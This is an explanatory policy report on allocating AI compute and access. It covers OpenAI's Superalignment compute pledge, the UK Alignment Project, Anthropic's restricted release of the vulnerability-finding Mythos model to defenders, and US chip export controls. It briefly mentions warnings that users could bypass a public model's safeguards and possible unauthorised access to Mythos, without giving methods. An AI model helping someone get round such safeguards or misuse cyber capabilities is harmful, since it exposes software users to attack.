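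Competition can also increase safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies a language model to firms that build competing products with it. Competition generally leads the product makers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. Customers can often notice toxic output and misinformation, two of the harms Tsoy considers, but they are less likely to notice that a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The market therefore gives companies less reason to prevent one.

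### OpenAI's promise of 20%

These models treat each developer as a single decision-maker, but in a real company the research teams compete for chips. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over four years.

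OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later, after both of its leaders had left. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it had never received anything close to 20% (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It depended on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. The team could request extra chips between budgets, but managers routinely refused. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

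The sources spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, complained publicly about the shortage after he resigned. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment and has since said it still upholds the commitment. According to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%.

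Part of the disagreement may come from the wording of the pledge. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. OpenAI also wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could count safety work done elsewhere in the company.

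The pledge also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's supply doubled every year, 20% of the original amount would be 2.5% of the total after three years. OpenAI could therefore fulfil such a pledge while the share of its compute going to safety shrank.

Competition is one possible reason for the shortage. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", which fits the model's assumption that companies cut corners on safety to win. Internal politics may also have contributed. The team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had voted in November 2023 to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Five sources said the team found it harder to get compute after that, while another said it had struggled from the beginning. Several said that when Sutskever left, the team lost the only member influential enough to argue for its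 share.

### Compute for outside researchers

An allocator can also give compute to safety researchers outside the racing companies. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this through the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended and keeping them under control. AISI launched the project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). The UK government also announced up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services.

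At $5.60 per GPU-hour, the AWS credits would buy about 1.2 million hours on H100s, or roughly 6% of the compute in the GPT-4 estimate. They could pay for many useful experiments, but not for training a leading model.

Researchers anywhere in the world can apply, whether they work at a university, start-up or non-profit or in an independent team, but they must pass due diligence checks. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI decides what each project needs and can combine cash for salaries, compute credits and help from its own researchers, so a team that mainly needs to hire people isn't limited to compute.

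OpenAI and Microsoft joined the funders in February 2026. OpenAI pledged $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), and the two companies' contributions took the total above £27 million, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The fund was supporting 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each if all the money went to them.

Griffin (2026) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that more than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed for the first awards, so fewer than one in thirteen succeeded. The recipients include LawZero, a non-profit developing what it calls a "Scientist AI". Other projects draw on mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Dividing the AWS credits equally would give each of the 60 teams about 20,000 GPU-hours, but some of these projects probably need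 hardly any compute, which leaves more for teams running large experiments. Griffin expected a second round of applications to open in summer 2026.

The project does less for research that depends on the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* argues that leading developers are uniquely placed to do this work, which requires access to their models and a lot of compute. This is probably true, but it also means that some of the most important safety research depends on companies' internal budgets. OpenAI's own safety team reportedly had to give up some of its more ambitious work because it couldn't get enough chips.

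### Whether earmarking works

Earmarking subsidised compute for safety is meant to stop developers from using it for performance, but it works poorly with companies that already do safety research, because they can cut their own safety spending in response. A company that uses 100 units of compute for safety and receives a grant of 40 units for that purpose can buy 60 units instead of 100 and spend the savings on performance. To guarantee an increase in safety compute, the grant would have to exceed 100 units.

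Even a binding safety requirement may achieve less than it seems to, because a safer company faces less risk when it pushes performance further. In Gan's simulation, three companies each use 50% of their compute for capability research, 5% for safety, and the rest to serve customers. If a rule raises the safety share to 25%, they all raise capability research to 75% and stop serving customers. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. If the rule also set capability research at the level best for the companies jointly, the probability would fall to about 4%.

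Gan's simulation probably exaggerates this reaction. The simulated companies get no benefit from serving customers, so they give them up willingly. Real companies need revenue from customers, partly to pay for their chips, so they would find it harder to shift so much compute into capability research.

Earmarking works better for outside researchers because they aren't trying to win the race. Jensen and colleagues note that their warning about careful developers does not apply to someone who cares only about safety. If outside researchers publish their results, every developer can use them and none gets a lead. Developers might still respond to better safety methods by racing faster, but in Gan's simulation of more productive safety research, this cancels only about 26–34% of the benefit.

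Outside researchers can still use the compute to improve performance, sometimes unintentionally. For example, training a language model to follow instructions can make it safer, but it also makes it more useful and easier to sell. The AWS usage records could show how many hours of compute a team used, but not whether its findings mainly improved safety or performance. AISI's researchers can judge this better if they stay in contact with the team.

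An allocator would do better to pay companies in the race part of the cost of each additional hour of safety work than to give them a fixed number of hours. The subsidy would cover only safety work beyond what the company already does, so that the company couldn't use it to replace its own spending. An auditor would need access to the company's internal usage records and a clear definition of safety work. Jensen and colleagues recommend research on a related idea, contracts in which developers commit to a certain level of safety in exchange for cheaper compute.

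A government could also build advanced AI itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances, partly because private competitors may respond by becoming more careful. A public project would not depend on a company keeping its promises, but it would add another developer to the race, so its caution would have to outweigh the effects of the extra competition.

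## Restricted release of cyber-capable models to defenders

The developer of a powerful model can decide who uses it first, and in cybersecurity the order matters a great deal. A bank can use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software, but a criminal can use it to find those flaws and break in. Restricted release gives the bank the model, and often the compute to run it, before criminals have anything as good. This follows the principle of putting protective technologies first, except that defenders and attackers want the same technology and only the timing of access differs.

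The developer usually allocates access, and it provides inference rather than chips. Researchers proposed this kind of structured access for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in 2022. A developer that keeps records of requests can watch for diversion more closely than a cloud provider that only rents out chips.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD's maintainers have since fixed it.

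Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of them could scan their own code, and many could also scan open-source code.

The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, $100 million would buy 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. Split equally among about 50 organisations, it would come to about $2 million each. For comparison, the million GPU-hours that Voltage Park promised to NAIRR were worth $5.6 million at the price in the GPT-4 estimate. Credits cost a developer less than their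 list price, so the company's expense was probably lower than the credits' stated value.

Microsoft and JPMorganChase could easily have paid for the tokens, but they couldn't have bought the model elsewhere, so for them the access had high additionality and the credits had little. An open-source foundation might need both access and credits. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations, compared with the $100 million it offered in credits. This ratio mattered because the model found flaws much faster than people could fix them.

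### What defenders found and fixed

In a progress update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. The newer model may not explain the whole increase, because the two versions contain different code and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

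Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. If the rest are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities.

Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to them. Across all levels of severity, Anthropic's public dashboard showed 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 known patches, according to a message on Openwall's security mailing list (2026). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Meanwhile, companies using Claude Security, a scanning product that ran on a less capable public model, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.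 Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the fact that companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source projects usually depend on volunteers.

Garrity, of the security data company VulnCheck, checked the public records after nearly five months. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he counted 26,153 findings, of which Anthropic had entered 2,736 in its disclosure ledger and marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers. Eighteen of the flaws had already been patched by the time Anthropic reported them, which is one drawback of a long reporting queue.

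Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its checked findings are real, because the ledger lists more withdrawn and duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. But those 247 make up 9% of the ledger, about what a 91.4% success rate would produce, although Anthropic may withdraw more as maintainers work through the rest. His evidence on severity is stronger. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, found one real vulnerability among the five reports received.

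### How access widened

In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the organisations were all chosen because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements.

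This criterion selects recipients for the value of protecting them rather than for a low risk of misuse. The two often go together; a large utility, for example, is easy to identify and has a lot to lose. But an essential company can still have poor security, and an outsider might then reach the model through its accounts. Anthropic was itself investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos in April, according to Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*.

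In August the company began offering customers the results of the model's work without direct access to the model. Large corporate customers could run Claude Security on Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and security firms started building it into their products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer receives a suggested patch or an alert but cannot give the model instructions, so judging each customer's intentions matters less. This arrangement still depends on customers scanning only code they own, because an attacker could also use a list of unfixed flaws.

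Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of direct access, which the company opened to applicants on 6 October. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier.

| Tier | Intended users | Typical work | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
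| Red Team Access | Organisations that test defences by simulating attacks | Authorised testing of ordinary systems | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Authorised high-risk testing | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For the second tier, an organisation must also state that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices, and provide evidence of its work, such as an accreditation or a redacted test report. Anthropic relies on the organisation's own statement about its security measures, so this check is weaker than the identity checks.

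Anthropic normally keeps programme participants' data to detect misuse, though some organisations are exempt. It bans extortion, election interference and several other activities in every tier. A security firm needs separate approval before using the model for clients, which limits one way access could be diverted. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic decides those applications too.

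### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI started with a wider group than Anthropic when it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. In April it added further tiers, and customers in the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with extra training for security work and fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this expansion with Anthropic's release to about 40 organisations a week earlier.

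The companies disagreed about who should decide which defenders get access. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program*, OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred automated checks based on evidence of trustworthiness. Such checks can treat more applicants alike and admit small defenders whom a company would never think to invite. But verifying people's identities does not establish their intentions, so the wider programme has to rely more on monitoring.

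Trusted Access later became the rules for a larger programme, OpenAI Daybreak. OpenAI says its users may work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. An organisation's administrator must turn Daybreak on for each user or project, and in some products the user then turns on reduced refusals for a particular request. Otherwise the normal safeguards apply. This keeps the more permissive settings away from staff and tasks that don't need them.

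OpenAI considers identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly when deciding how much access to approve. The last criterion requires judging who would do the most good, which is hard to reconcile with the company's objection to central decisions. Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction, from inviting partners to processing applications, and by October the two programmes had much in common.

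### Differential access and the volunteer maintainer

Both companies were putting into practice an idea that Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry by Design*, had named "differential access". They wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. The strategy is to shape access to AI so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers, and it has three versions for different levels of risk:

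- Promote Access, for lower-risk capabilities: the developer makes them openly available and encourages important defenders to adopt them.
- Manage Access, for medium-risk capabilities: the developer controls distribution and gives some defenders priority.
- Deny by Default: the developer withholds the capability from nearly everyone.

Even under the strictest version, IAPS wants developers to favour defenders. For example, a developer might send a defender the fix for a flaw but not the model that found it. Glasswing began close to Deny by Default, and the October tiers are a form of Manage Access.

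Suppose a volunteer maintains a file-compression library in the evenings, and thousands of products use it. In April she could have asked for access through Anthropic's programme for open-source maintainers, but she was more likely to hear from Anthropic after it had scanned her code. If it sent her ten reports of serious flaws and she fixed one every two weeks, which Anthropic says is the average, she would need 20 weeks to fix them all. By convention, whoever finds a flaw waits 90 days before making it public. She would have fixed about six by then, unless she could work on several at once.

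Since October she has been able to apply for Defense Access herself, and she could hear back within two days. She needs a paid plan, and on the Pro plan she also has to buy credits to use Mythos. At Mythos Preview's price, it would cost $275 for the model to read a million tokens of code ten times and write 200,000 tokens of analysis. She could also ask it to draft patches. The lowest-risk form of access is the scanning product that returns only results, but she is least likely to have it because it runs on Mythos for Enterprise customers.

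Volunteer maintainers of open-source software are mainly short of time. Someone has to check whether each vulnerability report is right, whether the patch breaks anything and whether the flaw matters in practice. In August, Anthropic launched a fund that offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source projects, beginning with a few large pilot grants. The fund is nearly nine times the size of the original cash donations, but credits can't pay a volunteer for an evening's work. Anthropic's partnership with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, aims to help maintainers sort through reports, which is closer to what they need.

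The researchers who wrote the framework make a similar criticism in Lawfare, arguing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete strategy for turning model access into better defences for the organisations that need them most. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* argues that government is best placed to help defenders put these tools to use. It also notes that companies design their programmes without seeing the classified intelligence that would show them which targets are under threat.

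### The US government's part in selection

The US government became involved mostly by restricting access. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, partly over security and partly over compute. Officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The National Security Agency was already using the model, and one of the newspaper's sources feared that more users would leave less capacity for the government.

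Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who was right without knowing the company's capacity. But the dispute shows that giving some users access to a model can leave less for others, because each user's requests occupy chips. The June expansion followed about a month later, after what Anthropic described as close collaboration with the government and others.

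On 12 June the government went much further and issued an export-control directive barring every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version with stronger safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company responded by shutting off both models for everyone. Amazon and other companies had warned that users could bypass the safeguards, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Officials also worried that one of Anthropic's partners, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China.

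Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the company had received no specific explanation, and that the weakness it understood to be at issue was narrow and exposed nothing other public models couldn't find. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The company had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but the directive also took the model away from defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the security industry.

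Two weeks later the Commerce Department itself chose the recipients, letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies listed in an annex, and to their foreign employees. The department had considered the risk of diversion and kept the controls in place for everyone else, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's 30 June announcement that the department had lifted the controls on both of the company's models.

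The episode lasted 18 days, but the US government still has a permanent role in Anthropic's highest tier, where the company and US officials review every application together. Those officials may know things about an applicant that Anthropic doesn't. But a foreign electric company that wants to test its grid in this tier must now satisfy the US government as well as Anthropic.

### Who waits

The first partners were among the richest companies in the world, which could already afford good security. The best argument for choosing them is that everyone else uses their software. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a village school can benefit by installing the update, without applying for access to the model. Giving the school the model would achieve much less. This argument does not apply to software that an organisation writes or configures for itself, as many hospitals and local governments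 do.

Early access also gives companies a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, got access before their competitors. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Published criteria and an application form give them less reason to lobby. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body could eventually take over such large cybersecurity projects, which would address the wider concern about private companies deciding who gets access.

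Foreign defenders waited longer for access. Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven*, drawing on the news site Rest of World, notes that most governments and central banks had none at first. The June expansion reached India, Japan, South Korea and many European countries, as well as NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*. It names no countries in Africa or Latin America. Patches to shared products also protect software in those regions, but banks there that write their own systems had to wait for the October tiers.

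Some help has gone to smaller public bodies in the United States. Anthropic has committed up to $15 million to cyber defence for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. Large states have joined too, with California and Texas among the first.

### How long the head start lasts

Restricted release is worthwhile only if defenders can use the time before attackers have equivalent models. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. Counting from the April launch, that would give the first partners a head start of 8 to 14 months. However, Anthropic benefits from a sense of urgency, and its prediction concerns what other developers can build, not what anyone can download. Researchers could measure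 how far each new open model lags behind Mythos Preview by comparing their scores on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic tests of how well models can exploit software flaws.

Public models were also a source of danger. Anthropic acknowledges that many of them can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. Part of the defenders' advantage therefore came from searching before attackers did, and they could have done that with public models.

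Defenders' progress is easier to measure than attackers'. The number of known open-source fixes on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 97 on 22 May to 421 about 14 weeks later, or roughly 23 a week. At that pace, maintainers would need about three years to fix the remaining serious flaws from the first scan, even if they ignored the minor ones. The true pace is probably higher, since some maintainers publish fixes without announcing them, and it could rise as models write more of the patches. But users must also install each update, which adds delay. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations said defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

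A head start of 8 to 14 months is therefore long enough for a company like Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in a single release, but far too short for many volunteer projects. An extra month would allow about 100 more open-source fixes at the measured pace. Doubling the pace for the whole period would allow 800 to 1,400 more. To work that fast, maintainers need paid help more than extra tokens.

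## Export rules that sort countries by trust

The June 2026 order that barred foreigners from Anthropic's strongest models was an export control. The United States has used the same body of law since October 2022 to limit which countries can buy AI chips. This is negative redistribution, since the government doesn't own the chips but can forbid a company to ship them.

### How a licence allocates chips

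A company that wants to send an advanced chip abroad may need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. BIS considers how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who will use it and where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. The regulations set a presumption of approval for some applications, which means officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Others face a presumption of denial, and the applicant has to persuade officials to make an exception. Some sales need no licence if the exporter meets certain conditions.

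BIS can control chips made in Taiwan because US law also covers foreign products made with American technology, software or equipment. A Taiwanese factory may therefore need the US government's permission to sell chips to a data centre in Brazil.

The first controls mainly targeted China. In October 2023 BIS extended them to countries including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), BIS had seen Chinese entities obtain restricted goods through third countries. Officials were now judging countries partly by the risk that goods sent there would be diverted to someone else.

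### Three groups of countries

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Members | Rule for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | The United States and 18 others, including Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the UK | No cap |
| Middle group | Most other countries, including Brazil, India and Poland | A cap for each country |
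| Restricted | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia | Licence presumed denied |

The middle group had about 120 members, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). The rule also sorted data centres by where the parent company had its headquarters, so a Chinese company's data centre in Germany counted as Chinese.

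BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it has about 15,800 TPP. The rule, archived by AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), capped each middle-group country at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

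### What Brazil could buy

Under the framework, any buyer in a middle-group country such as Brazil could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using up the country's cap. The buyer had to certify that it would stay within the limit and would not pass the chips to prohibited users. This exemption would have covered a Brazilian university that wanted a few hundred chips. It would also have covered an order as large as the five federal systems in the NAIRR pilot combined, which have 1,360 comparable chips. The overwhelming majority of orders were small enough to qualify, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

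Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until Brazil reached its cap and refuse after that. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count toward the cap. By the earlier estimate, 50,000 H100s could complete GPT-4's training run in about 16 days, so the cap allowed serious AI development but was too low for Brazil to keep up with the leading companies.

BIS could also double Brazil's cap to 100,000 H100s if the Brazilian government agreed to align its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

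A Brazilian company could apply to become a National Validated End User, an operator that BIS had vetted in advance. Each approved company had its own allowance of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that these chips did not count towards the country's cap. By 2027, two approved companies could have installed about 640,000 H100s while everyone else in Brazil shared 50,000. But approval generally depended on an arrangement between the US and Brazilian governments, so a careful company could fail to qualify because its government had not negotiated one.

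Cloud companies from the United States and its partners could apply for a broader "universal" status. They could then place up to 7% of their AI compute in any one country outside the partner group, and up to 25% in all such countries together. American companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 of them in Brazil.

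With these routes open, the cap mainly limited operators that BIS had not vetted, so the framework sorted individual companies almost as much as it sorted countries.

### Security conditions

Approved operators had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited assessor would check them every year. The rule also banned windows in the core server areas and required each site to have either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

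Operators had to report twice a year on how many chips they had and where. A national operator also had to give BIS a list of its customers and explain how it would check that no chips had left the country. BIS suggested doing this by measuring how long signals took to travel to secure servers nearby.

Operators also had to make sure that nobody used their chips for arbitrary surveillance or other human rights abuses. They needed permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the partner countries, or to rent compute to companies from outside those countries for training such models. They were free to let customers use finished models.

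These conditions went much further on misuse than the selection criteria of NAIRR or AIRR, which don't include it. They offered strong protection against theft and diversion but would have offered less against an approved customer who used a model to cause harm, because a list of customers shows little about what each one is doing.

### The case for sorting by country

An allocator can find out where a buyer is based much more easily than what the buyer intends to do. The buyer's country also affects enforcement after the sale. If a data centre secretly resells its chips, BIS needs local customs officers to trace them and local courts to punish the company. The White House chose its partners partly for their "robust technology protection regimes", and the larger cap gave other governments a reason to improve theirs. BIS could then concentrate on sales to countries whose authorities it had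 less reason to rely on.

BIS also wanted to act before anyone trained a dangerous model. In the framework's preamble, it warned that more capable models could help people without expertise develop weapons of mass destruction, and could assist cyberattacks and mass surveillance. If that is right, punishing the culprit afterwards would come too late. Sastry and colleagues would accept controls on compute to prevent this kind of harm.

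Besides preventing misuse, the White House wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails" and to keep the most advanced AI training in the United States. A country's group reflected its alliances and American commercial interests as well as the chance that someone there would misuse the chips.

Some of the resulting divisions are hard to justify by risk. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were partners, so the framework capped chips for Poland but not for Germany, although goods normally cross the border between them without customs checks. BIS based the restricted group on a list of countries under American arms embargoes, which includes Haiti, Eritrea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as well as China, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Haitian hospital that ordered a single H100 would have faced the same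 presumption of denial as a Chinese arms manufacturer, while a reckless company in a partner country could buy chips without a cap.

Nvidia called the framework "unprecedented and misguided", in a statement quoted in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), and complained of excessive bureaucracy. Nvidia had an interest in selling more chips, and the exemption for small orders would have spared universities much of that bureaucracy. A start-up in the middle group would have been affected sooner, since an order the size of Sarvam's award, 4,096 H100s, would have needed a licence.

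### From the framework to the rules of late 2026

Exporters never had to comply with the framework. In May 2025 the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). In July the White House issued an order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. The older controls stayed in force. They required licences for exports to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), but Brazil was not among them.

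The next big change favoured China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, an Nvidia chip with the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. A month later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for such chips. The new policy covers chips below 21,000 TPP, according to JD Supra (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in a BIS (2026) statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

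Under the conditions, exports must not reduce the production capacity available to US customers, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the quantity sold to US customers for domestic use, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Chinese buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

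The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes denial for the same chips if they come from another country. Nvidia's chips therefore travel from Taiwan to China through the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff on them. The tariff gives the government a financial reason to approve exports, much as cloud providers, which Sastry and colleagues would not trust to decide who gets large amounts of compute, have a financial reason to approve customers.

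In November 2026 BIS issued a rule that formally repealed the framework and replaced it, effective on the 19th. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the rule's two main parts. One deals with renting compute. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of compute, about 750 H100s, to companies from restricted countries. Separate data centres count as one if they pool their capacity. If a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use.

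Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). BIS will consider applications case by case. It exempts compute used only to recommend products or content, as on shopping sites and social media.

The other part requires a licence for any advanced chip going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The framework's exception for small orders no longer exists, so a Brazilian university that could have imported 1,700 H100s without a licence may now need one for eight. Brazil no longer faces a fixed cap, but its low-risk recipients have more paperwork than they would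 have had under the framework.

Under a separate arrangement for the UAE, exporters need a licence unless everyone involved in the sale is on a list of preapproved entities. This comes closer to assessing the recipient than a countrywide rule does, but how close depends largely on how companies get onto the list.

The part on renting may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules. BIS also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it.

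### Renting and smuggling

The new rule responds to a weakness that had been visible for years. As American controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could not lawfully buy these chips but seemed free to rent them in a neighbouring country. BIS now says its 2023 rules already covered some of these arrangements, for example when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute.

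The rental trade seems to have been far larger than direct sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is roughly five to six times Nvidia's direct sales of licensed chips to China, which came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, or $9.6 billion at an annual rate. The comparison is rough because the forecast is one bank's estimate and also reflects the new licences for five countries.

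Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were already waiting. If she is right, the chips will go to those customers instead. When demand exceeds supply, negative redistribution therefore benefits other buyers, even if the government does not choose them.

Smuggling is harder to measure than renting because the people involved hide it. Import figures can't separate the two, since a chip that enters Malaysia lawfully may stay there to serve Chinese customers or may be smuggled onward. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several federal agencies wanted to add a company called Megaspeed to a list of entities suspected of smuggling US technology to China, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026). A senator asked why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified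 warning about the company in May. The suspicion about Megaspeed is unproven, but the case suggests that enforcement can stall inside the government even after a warning.

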